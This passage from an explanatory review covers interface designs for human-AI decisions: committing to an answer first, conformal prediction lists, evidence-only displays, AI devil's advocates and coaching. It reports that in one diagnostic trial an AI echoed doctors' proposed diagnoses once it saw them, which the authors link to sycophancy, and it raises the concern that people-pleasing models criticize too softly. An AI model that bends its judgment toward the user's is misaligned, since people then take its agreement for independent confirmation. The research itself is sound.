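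On the clearer findings, radiologists who gave their answer before seeing the AI's were four points more accurate when the AI was wrong and two points less accurate when it was right. By the formula in the previous section, the two orders break even at an AI accuracy of 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.02), or about 67%. This AI was right on 94% of all findings, so the human-first order would lead to between one and two extra errors per hundred findings. The estimate is rough because the differences and the groups were both small. The radiologists also lacked the usual patient histories and extra views, and knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers.

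A larger trial with physicians gave a similar result. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American doctors to use a customized GPT-4 as either a first or a second opinion. The doctors worked for an hour on up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they proposed diagnoses, listed evidence for and against them, and chose a final diagnosis and next steps. In the human-first group, doctors answered using ordinary resources such as medical websites, then pasted their answers into the system. The system gave its own analysis and a table comparing the two, with a short critique of each diagnosis.

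The AI-first group scored 85%, and the human-first group scored 82%, up from 75% before seeing the AI's output. The AI alone averaged 87%. The three-point difference between the groups was not significant, but the trial was designed to detect a ten-point difference and could easily have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which would affect a patient most directly, the AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. Because the AI was so accurate, doctors had little chance to benefit from judging independently of it.

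The trial also found that the doctors' answers influenced the AI's. The researchers had instructed the system to analyze each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but it received both in the same message. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list of diagnoses contained all three that a human-first doctor had proposed 48% of the time when it had received the doctor's answers, compared with 3% when it had not. Everett and colleagues connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users.

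A doctor who commits to a judgment first and then pastes it into a chatbot may get back an answer partly shaped by it and take the agreement as confirmation. Software can avoid this by generating the AI's answer before the AI receives the user's, or in a separate conversation, and showing it only after the user has committed. The AI's answer is then as independent of the user's as it would be in an AI-first workflow.

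### Relying less without choosing better

Experiments on lay people have found little difference in accuracy when participants make their own predictions before seeing the AI's. Fogliato and colleagues report that a 2019 study of risk prediction by Ben Green and Yiling Chen found only marginal gains from this approach. In a 2021 experiment by Fogliato, Alexandra Chouldechova and Zachary Lipton, online participants read profiles of criminal defendants and predicted whether each would be arrested again. Accuracy did not clearly differ between people who saw an algorithm's prediction immediately and people who first made their own.

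Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalyzed the 2021 data and found that similar accuracy can hide two opposite effects. When a person's own judgment differs from the AI's, they can lose accuracy by following the AI too often or too seldom overall ("reliance loss"), or by following it about the right number of times but in the wrong cases ("discrimination loss").

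Suppose that a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and that the AI is right on 70 of them. Suppose also that a perfectly rational person could work out from the available information which side is right each time. That person would follow the AI 70 times and get all 100 right. Two less perfect users might do as follows:

| | AI-first user | Human-first user |
|---|---|---|
| Times the user follows the AI | 90 | 70 |
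| Best possible score when following it that often | 80 | 100 |
| Actual score | 74 | 76 |
| Reliance loss | 20 | 0 |
| Discrimination loss | 6 | 24 |

The AI-first user follows the AI 20 times too often. Even with perfect choices about when to do so, that user would get 20 questions wrong, and imperfect choices add six more errors. The human-first user follows the AI exactly as often as a rational person would but frequently picks the wrong occasions. The final scores are almost the same. (Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the most that combining the two judgments could add to the better of them alone. Here that is 100 − 70 = 30, since always following the AI would score 70.)

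These figures are invented, but the 2021 data showed a weaker version of this pattern. People who judged first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Committing to an answer brought their overall reliance on the algorithm closer to the ideal but didn't help them recognize when its prediction was better than their own judgment. Like the weight of advice, this analysis depends on knowing what people would have decided alone, which is harder to establish for people who saw the algorithm's prediction first.

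The radiology results look similar. Each finding is either present or absent, so whenever a radiologist and the AI disagreed, exactly one of them was right. In the human-first group, they disagreed on 11% of findings, and the AI was four points more accurate. Of all findings, about 7.5% must have been disagreements where the AI was right, and 3.5% disagreements where the radiologist was right. The same calculation for the AI-first group gives 6% and 3%. Human-first radiologists overruled the AI more often, but in both groups, radiologists who overruled it were right only about a third of the time. The published percentages are rounded, so the similarity between the groups could be partly luck.

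In some tasks, knowing when to rely on the AI matters more than relying on it the right amount overall. Guo and colleagues also reanalyzed an experiment in which people answered law school admission test questions with AI help. Participants relied on the AI somewhat too much, which hurt their performance only a little, but they lost far more by accepting its answers on the wrong questions. Answering first shows people where they disagree with the AI, but to resolve a disagreement they need evidence about who is more likely to be right, such as the AI's record on similar cases.

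### Writing a position before unlocking the text

A writer can decide what to argue before an AI supplies an argument, even though an essay has no single correct answer. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) built a writing tool on this principle and tested it with 398 people. Everyone wrote an essay of at least 200 words on the four-day workweek, using the same four source summaries. Some worked without AI, and some had an ordinary chatbot that would write text on request. A group of 107 began with a chatbot that offered guidance but would not write the essay for them. Its writing mode unlocked only when a language model detected a position and at least one supporting argument in the draft.

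Text copied word for word from the AI made up 27% of the average essay in the unlocking group, compared with 47% among users of the ordinary chatbot. Writers in the unlocking group used the AI more, sending an average of 7.7 messages compared with 3.4. About four in five of their messages went to the guidance mode. Of the 98 people who unlocked the writing mode, only 46 used it. Because the unlocking group had a coaching chatbot as well as a lock, the coaching may explain as much of the 20-point difference in copied text as the lock does.

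Su and colleagues added another group to test whether the writer's own contribution mattered or whether any delay would have the same effect. Its 94 members had the same two modes, but each person's writing mode unlocked at the same point as it had for someone in the original group. AI text made up 24.5% of their essays, not significantly different from the original group's 27%. On this measure, tying access to the writer's own ideas had no detectable effect beyond that of the delay.

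The comparison has serious limits. The researchers recruited the time-matched group after the others had finished, so the groups may have differed from the start. Also, 34 of the 94 people in the time-matched group never received the writing mode. Twelve submitted their essays before it was due to unlock, eight were matched with people who had never unlocked it, and a software fault kept it from the other 14. In the original group, only nine of 107 did not receive it. People without the writing mode would be expected to have less AI text in their essays, so the 24.5% may understate what a working delay would have produced. Of the 60 who did receive it, 38 had not yet written both a position and an argument when it unlocked, and 16 of those had a blank page.

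Everyone then judged, without AI help, eight short AI-written passages about the same sources. Half of the passages were flawed. Accuracy ranged from 62% to 66% across the four groups, with no significant differences. The unlocking group took 17.4 minutes, compared with 22.2 for users of the ordinary chatbot and 21 for people who had written without AI. Su and colleagues suggest that the unlocking group was faster because they had already done some of the thinking while working on their essays, but the people who wrote without AI had presumably done at least as much thinking and still took longer.

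Other experiments that Su and colleagues describe suggest that the best time for AI help depends on the task. In a 2025 study by Peinuan Qin and others, writers who came up with ideas alone before getting AI help produced more original ideas than writers who had AI help throughout. In a 2026 study by Jiayin Zhi and others, early access to AI improved critical thinking when people were short of time, but could impair it when they had enough time.

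### The price of committing first

The added time varies. The radiologists averaged just over three minutes per image in either order. The human-first doctors took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the comparison group, but the difference was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded six people who had not followed the procedure. In the essay experiment, the unlocking group spent 28 minutes writing, almost five minutes longer than users of the ordinary chatbot, and reported more effort. They made up the time in the second task, judging the passages, but someone who only needs the essay wouldn't have that task.

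A less visible drawback is that people may defend an answer because they have already given it. The human-first radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional diagnoses. When they disagreed with the AI, they deferred to it about 5% of the time, although the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of the disagreements that remained. According to research cited by Fogliato and colleagues, people find it hard to reverse a decision because they value what they have already invested in it, dislike contradicting themselves and look for evidence that they were right. In one of the cited studies, people regretted decisions more when they had reversed them, even if the reversal had improved the result.

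*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* reports a related gap among clinicians working on difficult kidney cases. Clinicians with AI support included the right diagnosis in their top three 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for those without it and 77.1% for the AI alone. Clinicians rarely changed a correct first answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's suggestions, so most of the 20-point gap between assisted clinicians and the AI alone probably came from correct suggestions that the clinicians did not adopt.

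In the trial by Everett and colleagues, even the 14 human-first doctors who never discussed a case with the AI changed some of their answers after reading its analysis. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. These doctors saw a table that set their reasoning beside the AI's, and they had to explicitly keep or revise each response. The radiologists saw only confidence figures and flags, and could move on without reconsidering anything. The tasks differed too much to credit the table alone for the doctors' revisions, but requiring people to examine the disagreement seems more promising than merely letting them change their answer.

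Fogliato and colleagues suggest keeping the AI-first order, which the radiologists in their study found more useful, and asking users for written reasons when they disagree with a high-confidence AI answer on a critical finding. That would spare users the extra step in most cases. But rejecting the AI's answer would then take more work than accepting it, which could increase overreliance on the AI for the findings where the radiologists had shown little sign of anchoring.

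## Showing several options, or the evidence, instead of one answer

In both workflows of the previous section, the user eventually sees a single answer from the AI and has to decide whether to follow it. An interface can instead offer a few answers to choose from, or show the evidence and let the user draw the conclusion. A language model can also write several drafts of the same text.

### Picking from a short list

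Suppose a supplier's handwritten total is hard to read. Instead of entering $710, the shop owner's software could offer $110, $170 and $710, and the owner, who remembers the order, could pick one. If the owner has to choose from the list, then

chance of a right final choice = chance the right option is on the list × chance the user picks it when it is there

If the list includes the right option 95% of the time, and the user picks it 80% of the time when it does, the user is right 76% of the time (0.95 × 0.80). A user who gets 60% right alone would gain 16 percentage points.

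A longer list is more likely to contain the right answer, but it usually makes that answer harder to pick out. A list of one is the AI's answer, so a user who must choose from it is exactly as accurate as the AI. A list of every possible answer always contains the right one but leaves the user with the original problem. A user choosing from a list may also be less accurate than the AI alone. If the AI's first choice is right 80% of the time and the user gets 76% right with the list, the user would do better to take the AI's answer.

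Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting the length of each list so that the lists contain the truth at a chosen rate. It needs an AI that scores every possible answer, and some past cases with known answers. With 99 past cases and a target of 95%, it works like this:

1. For each past case, record the score that the AI gave to the right answer.
2. Sort the 99 scores from highest to lowest and take the 95th as the cutoff.
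3. For a new case, list every answer that scores at least as high as the cutoff.

If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and it reaches the cutoff in 95 of them. With a cutoff of 0.10, a photograph that the AI scores at 0.97 for "dog" gets a list of one, while a blurry one scored at 0.45 for "dog", 0.30 for "wolf" and 0.15 for "fox" gets a list of three. A longer list is a sign that the AI is less sure.

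In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn that the guarantee holds only on average. If four-fifths of cases were easy, lists could contain the correct answer in 99% of the easy cases but only 79% of the hard ones, and the overall rate would still be 95%. A list also doesn't show which items are more likely, and the method doesn't account for what an expert knows that the AI doesn't.

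*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested such lists in a randomized trial with 450 people. Each person did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, labeling the emotion in a Reddit comment, or saying what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. Some worked without help, some always saw the AI's top three answers, and some saw conformal lists, which averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 answers. Both kinds of list included the correct answer about equally often, and participants could give an answer that wasn't listed.

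People with conformal lists were significantly more accurate than both other groups on all three tasks, but not consistently faster. They gained most when the list held a single answer, so some of the benefit came from cases where the list was effectively an ordinary recommendation. The trial had no group that always saw one answer, so it doesn't show that lists are better than single recommendations. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) cites an experiment in which lists were better. However, Cresswell and colleagues discuss only one such comparison, and its experimenters had hand-picked images to highlight cases where the AI's first choice was wrong or its lists were short.

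On two of the three tasks, the AI alone was more accurate than people given lists. In the emotion task, people with conformal lists got 59% right, compared with 67% for the AI's first choice. The lists contained the correct answer 92% of the time, so people picked it at most 0.59 / 0.92 = 64% of the time when it was listed. The AI's first choice would have been right in about 73% of those cases, but the interface did not show which answer that was.

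### Forbidding other choices

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) compared lists that people had to choose from with lists that let them give a different answer by selecting "Other". In the study, 2,751 people gave 194,407 answers as they sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. People working alone were right 76% of the time, and the AI was right 85% of the time. Across all the competitive settings for list length, people were more accurate when they had to choose from the list.

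The arithmetic makes this less surprising. If lists contain the right answer 95% of the time, choosing an answer outside the list can help in only 5% of cases. Users who find the right answer in 40% of those cases raise their overall accuracy by two percentage points. But users can also reject a list that contains the right answer, and if that lowers their accuracy on the other 95% of cases by just over two points, it cancels the gain.

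One objection to such a system is that it raises accuracy by removing freedom. An owner who knows that the total is $770 cannot enter it if the software offers only $110, $170 and $710. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) address this objection to their own kind of design. They define counterfactual harm as a case in which a person who would have been right alone is wrong when using the system.

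In the example with 95% coverage, suppose that people working alone would get 60% right whether or not the list contains the truth. The system then harms them in at least 0.05 × 0.60 = 3% of cases. The figure is exactly 3% if shortening a list that still contains the truth never turns a right answer into a wrong one. No experiment can verify that, because it would have to observe the same person making the same decision under two conditions at once. The researchers also consider a weaker assumption that experiments can test, that shorter lists containing the truth help people on average. Under that assumption, the harm in this example could be anywhere from 3% to 41%. Their method lets a designer set a limit on harm and choose list lengths that keep harm within it, but a stricter limit can reduce accuracy.

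Restricting choices can also improve decisions in tasks with many steps. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, had 1,600 people play a game about fighting a wildfire on a grid. At each step, the player chose a burning tile to put out, and the software blocked any tile that the AI rated well below its top-rated tile. With the best setting, players scored about 30% better than people who could choose any burning tile, and 2.3% better than the AI alone.

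That setting left players little freedom. They could choose only tiles rated in roughly the top tenth of the range between the AI's lowest and highest ratings. The 2.3% may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers used the same games to pick the best of dozens of settings and to measure its advantage.

### When the user adopts the AI's ranking

A list is more useful when the user brings an independent judgment to it. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) analyzes an algorithm that ranks several options and shows its top few to a person, who picks the one they rank highest. The algorithm's ranking and the person's both contain random errors. The main analysis uses the Mallows model, in which each additional pair of options in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by the same factor.

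The researchers prove that a person and an algorithm together find the best option more often than either would alone if the person ranks the options independently, is as accurate as the algorithm and sees exactly two options. They also prove that under an extreme form of anchoring, where the person takes the algorithm's order as the truth and makes random errors around it, the pair does worse than the algorithm alone, however accurate either of them is.

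For example, suppose an algorithm ranks three options and shows a person the top two, and a ranking becomes about 2.7 times less likely with each pair of options it puts in the wrong order. The algorithm's first choice is the best option 67% of the time, and its list of two contains the best option 91% of the time. When the list does contain it, an equally accurate person who judges independently picks it 76% of the time, so the person and algorithm together succeed in 69% of cases. A fully anchored person with the same error rate picks it only 61% of the time, so together they succeed in 55% of cases.

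The proof matches each case where the person helps with one where the person does harm. The options are A, B and C, and A is the best.

1. The person can improve on the algorithm only when its first choice is wrong. For example, the algorithm ranks them B, A, C, and the person ranks them A, B, C and picks A.
2. Now swap A with the algorithm's first choice in both rankings. The algorithm ranks them A, B, C, and the person ranks them B, A, C and picks B. The person has now done harm. Swapping in this way pairs every helpful case with exactly one harmful case.
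3. The algorithm's ranking is closer to the truth in the harmful case, so it is more likely to occur.
4. An anchored person's ranking differs from the algorithm's by the same amount in both cases, so it is equally likely in both.
5. Each harmful case is therefore more likely than its helpful partner, and the person does more harm than good.

Step 4 no longer holds for an independent person. Their errors are departures from the truth, so they are more likely to put A first than B.

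The theorem applies to people who adopt the algorithm's ranking and then depart from it at random, without adding any knowledge of their own. It also assumes that they can't choose anything outside the list. It doesn't apply to someone who copies the ranking exactly, because that person would always pick the algorithm's first choice and do just as well. In simulations with partial anchoring, the person and algorithm together could still beat the algorithm alone if the anchoring was weak or the list was short.

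This gives designers a reason to hide the AI's order, as the interface in the trial by Cresswell and colleagues did, or to ask for the user's own ranking first. But hiding the order withholds useful information, especially when the AI is the better judge. In the three-option model, if the algorithm is even slightly more accurate than the person, there is almost no room for the pair to do better than the algorithm alone. The wildfire players beat an AI that was much better than they were alone, perhaps because the software gave them a choice only when the AI rated several tiles almost equally. The algorithm in the three-option model, by contrast, always offers two options, even when its first choice is far more likely to be right.

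### Evidence without a recommendation

In Tim Miller's proposal for "evaluative AI," the user considers a hypothesis and the system shows the evidence for and against it, without recommending an answer. The user can then do the same for the alternatives. Miller argues that this would reduce both overreliance and underreliance and leave people in control of the decision.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a version of this with 302 people, who judged whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. They saw six features, such as age and location. For each feature, the system calculated a weight of evidence:

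weight = log (probability of the feature if the hypothesis is true / probability of the feature if it is false)

If a certain construction quality occurs in 60% of high-priced houses and 20% of other houses, the ratio is 3 and the weight is positive, so the feature supports "high". A ratio below 1 gives a negative weight, which counts against "high".

One group saw the AI's recommended price and the evidence about it. Another saw the same evidence, but the interface did not show which price it referred to. The evaluative group saw the evidence about all three prices and no recommendation.

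| | Recommendation with evidence | Evidence about one unnamed price | Evidence about all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Underreliance | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Time for the whole task | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

The evaluative design beat recommendations on the Brier score, which rewards people for being confident when right and unsure when wrong. It took no significant extra time, though with more than three hypotheses there would be more to read. The advantage was small, and no group did well. Reporting 50% confidence in every answer would have scored 0.25, better than any group's average.

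The study also deliberately made the AI wrong about half of the houses, which favors any interface that makes people follow the AI less. Compared with recommendations, the evaluative design lowered overreliance by 20.6 points and raised underreliance by 6.6. If those differences stayed the same with a better AI, recommendations would lead to more accurate decisions than the evaluative design once the AI was right more than 0.206 / (0.206 + 0.066) = 76% of the time, even if users corrected every wrong answer they rejected. If they corrected only half, the threshold would be about 61%.

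Le and colleagues also asked 95 other people to explain their decisions. Those who saw evidence about all three prices used it more often than the other groups did, and some noticed when two prices had similar support. But the evidence could also mislead them. For one house, all of it favored "medium" and some counted strongly against "high". Everyone in the evaluative group chose "medium", but the right answer was "high". Showing evidence that points so clearly to one answer has much the same effect as recommending that answer.

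### Several drafts

A language model can write three replies to a supplier almost as easily as one. The extra drafts help only if at least one of the three is good and the user recognizes it. If each draft independently had a 20% chance of containing a misreading of the contract, all three would be wrong less than 1% of the time. But drafts that come from the same model and the same documents may well share a misreading. If they always did, the chance that all three were wrong would still be 20%, and the user could not treat their agreement as evidence that they were right.

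Showing several drafts can widen the owner's thinking only if the drafts differ in something that matters. Suppose the owner doubts a charge, and all three drafts agree to pay it and differ only in tone. The owner may compare the tones and never consider refusing. If one draft agreed to pay, another asked for proof of delivery and a third refused, the owner would be choosing what to do about the charge.

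Reading several options takes longer than reading one, and a longer list can make choosing harder even when each item is a single word. When Cresswell and colleagues lengthened the conformal lists in the emotion task from an average of 2.5 labels to 2.8, accuracy fell from 59% to 57%, though they did not test whether the difference was significant. Those tasks had one right answer, so they don't show whether several drafts give a writer new ideas. Users who choose a finished draft also compose little themselves, which may weaken their memory of the text, as Chen and Gero's results suggested.

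## AI as critic and devil's advocate

An AI critic raises objections, missing considerations or questions about the answer a user already favors, whereas an AI adviser supplies the answer. If a shop owner has chosen a draft reply in which she agrees to pay a disputed charge, a critic might ask whether anyone signed for the delivery. The owner then has to work out whether a missing signature would matter.

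Groups were appointing devil's advocates long before AI to keep everyone from agreeing too soon. A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view without necessarily believing the argument. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared these appointed critics with people who really disagreed. In an experiment described in Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018), participants considered a compensation case with what seemed to be other people, whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. Two of these people agreed with the participant that compensation should be low. In some versions, a third argued for a high amount, using identical arguments whether they were presented as a sincere opinion or as a response to the experimenter's request for a devil's advocate.

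*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that the appointed critic mainly prompted people to think of more support for the view they started with. The paper's own experiment, which counted and graded the solutions people came up with, again favored real dissent. The arguments were identical and only the listeners' beliefs about the speaker differed, so the difference can't be explained by appointed critics arguing less convincingly, a common explanation that may hold in live discussions. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that you can't argue with someone who is pretending.

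A language model can argue fluently for any position and has no standing in the group to lose, so it avoids two of the human advocate's problems. It still has the third, because everyone knows it is there to object. According to Nemeth, though, a single challenge to a unanimous majority frees other people to disagree, even if the challenger is wrong, so the model may still help.

### From a position to an objection

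Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*, built a critic that joined a group chat. A critic of this kind has to get four things right:

1. It has to detect someone's position. This one sorted each message into analysis, a question or neither, and went further only with analysis. A critic that mistakes thinking aloud for a conclusion will attack a view nobody holds.
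2. It needs a target, such as the group's majority view or another AI's recommendation. This one replied only to people who agreed with its target. A fixed target means that it objects even when the target is right.
3. It has to word the challenge. This one sometimes repeated itself or asked about facts that the group had no way to find out, and participants mocked or ignored it.
4. It has to choose a moment. The earlier steps took this critic so long that the conversation had sometimes moved on before it replied.

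Chiang and colleagues tested an AI devil's advocate with 350 people in 120 groups, which started with three members each. The groups predicted whether eight criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Members made their own predictions, saw a prediction from a separate AI model, discussed the case and voted. The researchers deliberately weakened this model by leaving Black defendants with relatively few earlier crimes out of its training data. It predicted correctly for 37.5% of those defendants and 62.5% of the others. Some groups had no devil's advocate. In the rest, one based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 opposed either the model's prediction or the group's initial majority opinion. It either posted three short challenges at the start or kept replying throughout.

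Only the critic that opposed the AI and kept replying significantly raised accuracy. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or roughly seven percentage points at most for a right-or-wrong decision. It was barely significant (*p* = 0.047) and would not have been after a standard correction for testing four critics. The gain also came mainly from the types of defendants in the AI's training data. The critic received the AI's prediction but no information about the gaps in that data, so it had no basis for objecting more strongly where the AI was weakest.

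Neither version of the AI critic that argued against the majority's view made a significant difference. Chiang and colleagues suggest that its arguments may not have been persuasive enough, or that people may have become less willing to talk when it attacked their own views. Only 17 groups had the version that kept replying, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

People who had the most successful critic rated their own performance lower than any other group did. They also rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 among people without a critic. A designer who relied on these ratings might have dropped the only version that improved decisions.

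### Speaking up to seniors

An AI critic might also help someone who disagrees but is afraid to say so. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) put 48 Korean participants into 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors believed they controlled part of the junior's pay. Their instructions favored a safe choice of team leader or contractor, while the junior's favored an ambitious one. Each group held one discussion without AI and another in which OpenAI's GPT-4o posted a counterargument after about every eight messages.

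With the AI, average satisfaction with the decision rose from 5.31 to 5.89 on a seven-point scale. Psychological safety, the feeling that one can speak up without being punished, did not change significantly. One junior doubted the AI was worth the effort, since deciding without it would take less energy if the outcome would be the same anyway.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, studied 96 people in 24 groups. Some of the paper's figures match the 2025 results exactly, so the larger study probably includes the smaller one, and the two should not count as independent evidence. In half of the groups, the AI posted only its own counterarguments. In the other half, the junior member could also send the AI a private message, which the AI reworded and posted as its own view. Lee, Kim and colleagues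 (2025) had proposed this relay in *Amplifying Minority Voices* as a way to make dissent safer.

| Juniors' average rating (1 to 7) | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The relay had the opposite of its intended effect. Juniors saw the group ignore their views, and the seniors didn't know that those views came from a person. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. Nemeth's appointed advocates had less effect than real dissenters using the same words, and here real dissent seems to have had less effect because it appeared to come from a machine. The comparison is inexact because no group received the juniors' messages under a human name.

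Each AI column is based on only 12 juniors. The tasks had no right answer, so the ratings measure how people felt about the discussion, not whether they decided well. About 80% of the final decisions matched the seniors' preference, which gives some support to the doubtful junior's view.

### A facilitator for hiring decisions

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose among three job candidates. The correct choice was the candidate with the most "exceptional" ratings, but each member saw only some of the ratings, and each member's set made a different candidate look best. To find the correct one, members had to share the ratings only they had seen.

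The AI facilitator could summarize the discussion, prompt quiet members or play devil's advocate. It had no access to the ratings. When someone posted a message, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored each action from 0 to 100 for how much it would help. Playing devil's advocate scored higher when people agreed quickly without exploring alternatives. If the best score was above 70, the model wrote a message, but the system discarded it if anyone had posted in the meantime.

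With the facilitator, 56.5% of groups chose the right candidate, whether it wrote to the whole group or privately to each member, compared with 32.6% of groups without it. The experiment can't show how much of this gain came from the devil's advocate, because the facilitator always had all three actions available. A group counted as right only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with the facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the gain may therefore have come from persuading the last member who disagreed.

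A larger experiment found no such gain. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), 281 groups chose a city for a sporting event, again with information divided among the members. A GPT-4o facilitator led the groups to share more information but did not significantly affect their final choice. Córdova and colleagues credit their result to the choice of actions and better timing, but the two experiments also used different models and tasks.

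### Arguing with designers

In design work, an AI critic can change what the user is trying to make. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) asked 45 design students to improve a city website for reporting problems such as potholes. After a first attempt, 15 students reflected on their own, 15 followed written prompts about conflicts between the people affected, and 15 received two rounds of four objections from an AI, each from the viewpoint of someone affected. When the AI objected that some older people have no smartphone or computer, one student changed a chatbot that answered every question into one that passed people on to the city's call center.

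| Average per student in the second attempt | Own reflection | Written prompts | AI critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| New ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |

Both forms of help led to significantly more editing than reflection alone, but did not differ significantly from each other. Much of the benefit may therefore come just from thinking about conflicts, which a page of instructions can prompt more simply than an AI can. The AI did have a clearer effect on how much students felt the exercise had changed their thinking. Han and Martelaro counted edits and collected the students' own ratings, but no outside judges compared the quality of the designs.

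The students could also mark parts of their design as closed to further objections, and 11 of the 15 did so. Some protected their plans to use AI or a chatbot. This control leaves the designer in charge, but it also lets people shield the ideas they are most attached to, which may be the ones that most need criticism.

### The case for provocation

Advait Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, has argued that AI should challenge people rather than obey them. When an AI produces the first draft of a piece of work, the user's main job is to judge it, and an assistant that merely complies helps little with that. Sarkar and others propose "provocations", short critiques or alternatives that appear beside the AI's output. *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (von Davier, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares the principle to peer review, in which people gain confidence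 in an idea when it survives a challenge.

They add that a provocation should draw on knowledge of the field. Where a general critic might ask "Why?" about an interpretation of a painting, their ArtBot might ask whether the interpretation changes once the user learns that the artist worked during a revolution. Another of their tools, Privy, asks software developers about specific privacy risks and makes them judge how serious each one is.

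The evidence for this refinement is thin. Thirteen people tried ArtBot and 12 tried the AI version of Privy, and nobody compared either tool with one that asked general questions. Von Davier and colleagues describe the advantage over general questions as speculation. Some experts found the challenges condescending or redundant, while some novices treated the tools as authorities, which replaces one kind of overreliance with another.

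### Doubt, routine and soft criticism

A critic can talk people out of right answers. Its objection is evidence of a mistake only if it is more likely to object when the answer is wrong:

odds of a mistake after the objection = odds before × (chance of objecting if the answer is wrong / chance of objecting if it is right)

A devil's advocate that always objects does so equally often to right and wrong answers, so only the content of its objection can justify a change of mind. Suppose a more selective critic objects to 80% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones, and the AI it criticizes is right 95% of the time. In 100 cases, the user would see four objections to wrong answers and 38 to right ones. The user should therefore usually keep the AI's answer, unless the objection points to something they can check, such as a missing signature.

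Chiang and colleagues come closest to measuring this danger. They report no significant drop in how often groups followed the AI when it was right. But their AI was right only about 56% of the time on average, so the result is weak evidence about how a critic would affect groups using a highly accurate AI.

Criticism can also become routine. One senior in the 2025 experiment by Lee and colleagues said the AI was a useful trigger at first but became easier to ignore over a discussion of only 20 minutes. Having the AI speak only when a challenge seems useful, as the hiring facilitator did, might delay this, but Córdova and colleagues did not compare that approach with a fixed schedule. In their 2026 paper, Lee and colleagues suggest requiring each member to reply to a counterargument before the group votes. That would make the critic a cognitive forcing function, and people can click through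 those without much thought.

A model trained to please people may also criticize too softly. Seniors in the 2026 study noticed that the AI's stance shifted with the group's consensus, which made it less credible. Training may not be the cause, because the researchers had designed the AI to empathize first and then object gently. Han and Martelaro instead made their critic's tone adversarial. One student was discouraged because it seemed to attack everything, while another ignored the tone and focused on the content. Instructions can evidently make a critic sound harsher, but none of these experiments tested whether it still held back its most serious objections. Researchers could test that by planting serious flaws in a plan and counting how many the critic raises when the user sounds confident versus unsure.

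## Assistants that coach instead of answering: boosts and nudges

A shop owner who revises a plan because an AI critic objected may need the critic again for the next plan. Other assistants try to make people better at the task themselves. The terms for this difference come from public policy. *Nudging and Boosting* (Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff, 2017) divides ways of improving decisions into nudges, which steer a choice by how it is presented, and boosts, which build a skill that the person keeps.

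An employer who enrolls staff in a pension plan unless they object is nudging them, because the method relies on people's tendency to do nothing. A boost with the same goal would teach them about managing money. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff describe an experiment in which small-business owners learned to keep business and household money in separate drawers, with a written IOU for any transfer between them. At the end of the month, they could find their profit by counting the business drawer. This rule of thumb improved their financial practices more than standard accounting lessons did.

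Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff propose a practical test for telling nudges from boosts, which is to remove the intervention. If people go back to behaving as they did before, it was probably a nudge, and if the change persists, it was more likely a boost. They add that a nudge can turn into a boost if people encounter it often enough to form a lasting routine.

The natural way to apply the test to an AI interface is to remove the AI and measure how well users perform without it. The result means little without a comparison group. Suppose users solve 60 of 100 problems before a month with a coaching assistant, and 68 without it afterward. If a group that practiced from a textbook reaches 70, the assistant's users may have improved only because they practiced. Measuring performance also helps distinguish a skill from a habit, since an owner who got used to opening every invoice may keep doing so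 without knowing what to look for.

### Sorting interface features

| Feature | Likely result once it is gone | Category |
|---|---|---|
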